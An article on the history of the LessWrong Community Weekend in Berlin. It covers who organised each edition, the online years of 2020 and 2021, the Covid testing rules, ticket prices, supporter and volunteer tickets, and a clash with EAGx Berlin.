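The people who come back every year rely on a much smaller group that books the hostel, reads the applications and orders the food without pay. Its members have changed often, and in 2020 it was unclear whether anyone would do the job again.

### The names under the posts

The five organisers who signed the first invitation also signed the 2014 retrospective and, with Anne and Marcel, the next announcement. Tristan's name was missing from the follow-up to *European Community Weekend 2015* in early July of that year.

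Nino, Christian, Marcel, Daniel, "J*", Alexander and Irina signed the 2016 invitation, which LessWrong Deutschland published. Three or four of the seven were new, depending on whether "J*" was John. Of the five founders, only Alexander and Christian certainly signed for all of the first three editions. The signatures suggest that newcomers joined while experienced people were still there to teach them, though they don't show who did most of the work.

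After that the organisers stopped listing their names and from 2017 signed as "The Community Weekend organizers and LessWrong Deutschland e.V.", although Marcel Ackermann, probably the Marcel of the earlier posts, sent LessWrong Deutschland's invitation that year. Linda Linsefors ran the 2020 edition, and a team from Cologne and elsewhere ran the 2021 one. Prowbell (2023) opened applications for the tenth edition in *LessWrong Community Weekend 2023*. The users UnplannedCauliflower and jt did the same a year later, according to LessWrong's *Community Page* (2020), a running list of event posts.

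In 2014 readers wrote to John and Tristan at their private email addresses, and the 2015 edition had a mailbox with the year in its name. For 2016 the organisers set up a mailbox without a year in its name. It was easy to hand over, and their successors were still using it in 2024.

### LessWrong Deutschland e.V.

The association probably began in the second half of 2015, though nobody seems to have published exactly when or why. The organisers did not mention it in July 2015, but it signed the invitation for 2016, which another post linked to on 19 December 2015. The invitation had probably been up since about early November, judging by the reader who could not commit ten months ahead. The association may also have existed for a while before it signed anything.

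A likely reason is the amount of money involved. In 2014 at least some participants seem to have paid John directly, and 47 tickets at €70 come to about €3,300. For 2015 the organisers sold 80 places at €150, or €12,000. At today's size, 250 regular tickets at €250 would bring in €62,500, before any discounts or donations. Few volunteers would want to pass that much through a private account. By 2020 the association had its own bank account, which also received donations for the event.

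### A free ticket for next year's organiser

In February 2020 the organisers sent an announcement from the LessWrong Community Weekend account, offering a single free ticket to whoever would commit to being main organiser in 2021. They explained that somebody had to fill the position each year. They described the job as mostly remote project management, aimed at making the event happen, making it financially sustainable and making it great. They promised to teach the new organiser everything necessary.

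The offer would have let a successor watch one edition closely before running the next. It was little pay for a job that would take much of a year, since a regular ticket cost €175. It's unknown whether anyone accepted. The pandemic reached Europe within weeks, and there was no weekend at Wannsee that September.

### The first online edition, 2020

Linsefors kept the planned dates but dropped the Monday, so the free online edition ran from Friday 11 to Sunday 13 September 2020. After closing applications, she wrote in a comment under *Online LessWrong Community Weekend* that she expected about 120 participants. This is the closest figure to a head count for any edition after 2015, but it counts people she had accepted, who could easily skip a free online event. She also offered to let in a few latecomers in exchange for a bribe, and said she was serious, because paying would keep them from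 making a habit of being late.

A shared calendar replaced the wall planners. The event centred on Discord, a text and voice chat service where people found links to everything else. Linsefors planned to use Zoom or Google Meet for the opening, the closing and the more popular talks. She chose a service called Icebreaker for "speed-friending", a series of short conversations with strangers.

The time between sessions, when people at Wannsee run into each other, was the hardest part to move online. Linsefors chose CozyRoom for this, a platform still under development, and its makers offered to set up a special server so that more participants could use it at once. She discouraged sessions that required people to install anything.

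Going online also made the weekend easier to join from far away. One commenter asked for a way to donate from the United States, where sending money to a German bank account is awkward. The next year, another asked whether the schedule used US Eastern time. These two comments aren't enough to tell how many participants lived outside Europe.

### The organiser fund

Linsefors believed most people wanted to return to Berlin in 2021, but warned that this might not happen, "since the usual organisers are tired of doing all that work for free". She asked participants to donate €10 to €50 each to LessWrong Deutschland, marking the transfer for an "LWCW Organiser fund". Half of the money would go to past organisers as back pay, and half would be a bounty for future ones.

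If all 120 participants had given the suggested amount, the fund would have collected between €1,200 and €6,000. Half of that, €600 to €3,000, would have gone to the whole team of future organisers. Surely not everybody gave, and even €3,000 could not have paid a team for months of work at normal wages. The money might have worked as a thank-you, or persuaded somebody who already half wanted the job.

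Nobody appears to have published how much the fund collected or who received the money. The 2021 team did not mention the fund in their announcement. In 2022 an organiser wrote that "we're all doing this stuff in our free time", and the organisers have called themselves unpaid in every main announcement since 2023. The bounty may have gone to somebody in between, but it did not lead to regular pay.

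### The second online edition, 2021

The people who took over in 2021 introduced themselves in *Online LessWrong Community Weekend* as "a new team from Cologne and a couple other places". Some main organisers from earlier years joined them to help preserve the atmosphere. The event ran online again from 10 to 12 September, with a new Discord server. The team did not explain why it stayed online. The pandemic is the obvious reason, but tired organisers in Berlin could have been another. People in several cities can also run an online event together without booking a hostel.

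The organisers reused much of the previous year's text and said the list of platforms was identical, although CozyRoom was no longer on it and Icebreaker had changed its name to Gatheround. Several applicants were waiting for replies that had gone to their spam folders.

At least one session from 2020, the Aumann Agreement Game, had been good enough to repeat, and the organisers remembered it as "great fun". The game is named after Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. A reader was building a website where up to four people could play it. The number of participants in 2021 is not known.

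### The return to Wannsee and the Covid rules

The weekend went back to the hostel in August 2022. When a commenter on *Less Wrong Community Weekend 2022* asked about online sessions, the organisers said there would be none, because much of the value came from personal contact. They decided against recording sessions for the same reason.

At first the organisers expected to need few precautions, and they said openly that a few infections among participants were quite likely. Closer to the date, they asked everyone to have the best vaccination available to them and required a test within 24 hours of arrival. Anyone who tested positive had to stay at home and might get a refund, "depending on our financial situation". The organisers were still considering daily tests, more outdoor spaces and recommending masks.

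A year later the organisers called the policy a resounding success, with no transmission at the event as far as they knew. Covid usually takes a few days to cause symptoms, so many people who caught it during a three-night stay would have fallen ill at home, and the organisers would have known only if those people told them. Their claim is good evidence against a large outbreak but much weaker evidence against one or two infections.

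From 2023 the organisers supplied rapid Covid tests themselves. They required everyone to take one on arrival and encouraged participants to take another each morning before leaving the bedroom. By 2024 they no longer claimed zero transmissions and wrote that testing had kept infections "at a minimum". In *LessWrong Community Weekend 2025* they considered dropping the tests if case numbers were low. They kept the arrival test for 2026 and, in *LessWrong Community Weekend 2026*, gave the risk of long Covid as the reason.

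### What a ticket costs

The table shows the regular price for each in-person edition and for the one planned in 2020. A dash means no supporter price is known.

| Edition | Regular ticket | Nights | Price per night | Supporter tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | €70 | 2 | €35 | – |
| 2015–2018 | €150 | 2 | €75 | – |
| 2019 | €200 | 3 | €67 | €300/400 |
| 2020 (planned) | €175 | 3 | €58 | €300/400 |
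| 2022 | €150 | 3 | €50 | €200/300/400 |
| 2023 | €200 | 3 | €67 | €250/300/400 |
| 2024 | €250 | 3 | €83 | €300/400/500+ |
| 2025 | €250 | 3 | €83 | €300/400/500+ |
| 2026 | €225–275 | 3 | €75–92 | €300/400/500+ |

The price per night more than doubled after the first edition in 2014, but since 2015 the ticket has included all meals at the hostel instead of only breakfast.

The price per night then fell. In 2019 the organisers charged €50 more than the year before but added a night (LessWrong Deutschland, 2019), and in 2022 three nights cost as much as two had in 2018. The organisers don't seem to have explained why 2022 was so cheap. The price then rose by two thirds in two years. A night in 2025 still cost only 11% more than in 2015, a smaller rise than that in German consumer prices over the decade. The weekend has therefore become slightly cheaper in real terms for people who can stay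 all three nights.

The organisers say nobody makes money from the event, and in 2023 they listed the venue, food and equipment as the main things tickets pay for. In 2014 an organiser thought some participants might have paid in bitcoin, but by 2022 the team took only European bank transfers. An organiser said bookkeeping was "boring and arduous enough" without a PayPal account or a crypto wallet, and suggested that anyone without a suitable bank ask a friend to pay.

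### Supporters and Angels

Supporter tickets let people who can afford it pay extra. In 2020 the organisers called them "Bayesian Conspirator" tickets and promised to spend the extra money on cheaper places for others, a bigger cuddle fort and more kinds of snacks. The cheapest supporter ticket that year cost €125 more than a regular ticket. Since 2022 the difference has usually been €50, which probably attracts more supporters but raises less from each.

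At 2025 prices, five supporters paying €300 each, or one paying €500, cover one free place. In *LessWrong Community Weekend 2026 applications are open* (2026), the organisers credit supporters with making financial help possible, though the number of supporters is unknown. They tell people held back only by the price to apply anyway. In 2022, applicants asked for help after they were accepted, so a request could not hurt their chances of getting in.

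Other participants pay less because they work at the event. For 2020 the organisers planned seven volunteer tickets at €120. In 2022 they called these helpers "Angels" and charged them half price, €75. Felix, who coordinated them, divided the work into three blocks and asked each Angel to commit to at least one:

- Build-up began at nine on Friday morning, about six hours before the official start. Angels prepared the workshop rooms, put up signs and built the cuddle fort.
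- During the event they mainly refilled the snack tables between sessions.
- Teardown on Monday would take up to six hours.

Felix had enough people for the snack tables but too few for teardown, when everyone is tired and some have trains to catch. An Angel who worked six hours saved €75, or €12.50 an hour. Later, the organisers waited until July or August to ask for volunteers, because by then people know better how much they can take on. They also asked a few to arrive on Thursday.

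### The clash with EAGx Berlin

In 2023 the organisers looked forward to EAGx Berlin because they expected it a few weeks before their own event and hoped it would bring interesting people to the city. In 2024 the two events clashed, which the organisers called "an unkind choice". One commenter found the choice easy, pointing out that Europe had other EAGx conferences that year, in the Nordic countries and in Utrecht, but only one LWCW.

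The organisers responded with a cheaper ticket that covered three nights in a four-bed room with breakfast. They explained in *LessWrong Community Weekend 2024* (2024) that they would decide on most applications by the end of June, while EAGx would handle its own in July, so anyone who waited for EAGx and was rejected might find LWCW closed too. Applicants therefore first bought a regular LWCW ticket for €250. Those whom EAGx also accepted could write to the organisers and get the difference back, while the rest kept a full place at Wannsee.

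*LessWrong Community Weekend 2024 [applications closed]* (2024) gives the ticket price as €150 in its questions and answers but €100 in its price list. €150 is more likely, because it comes with an explanation of how the ticket works. The refund would then have been €100, and somebody may have put that in the price list by mistake. At €150, the bed and breakfast made up 60% of the regular price, leaving €100 for lunches, dinners, snacks and everything else the organisers provide.
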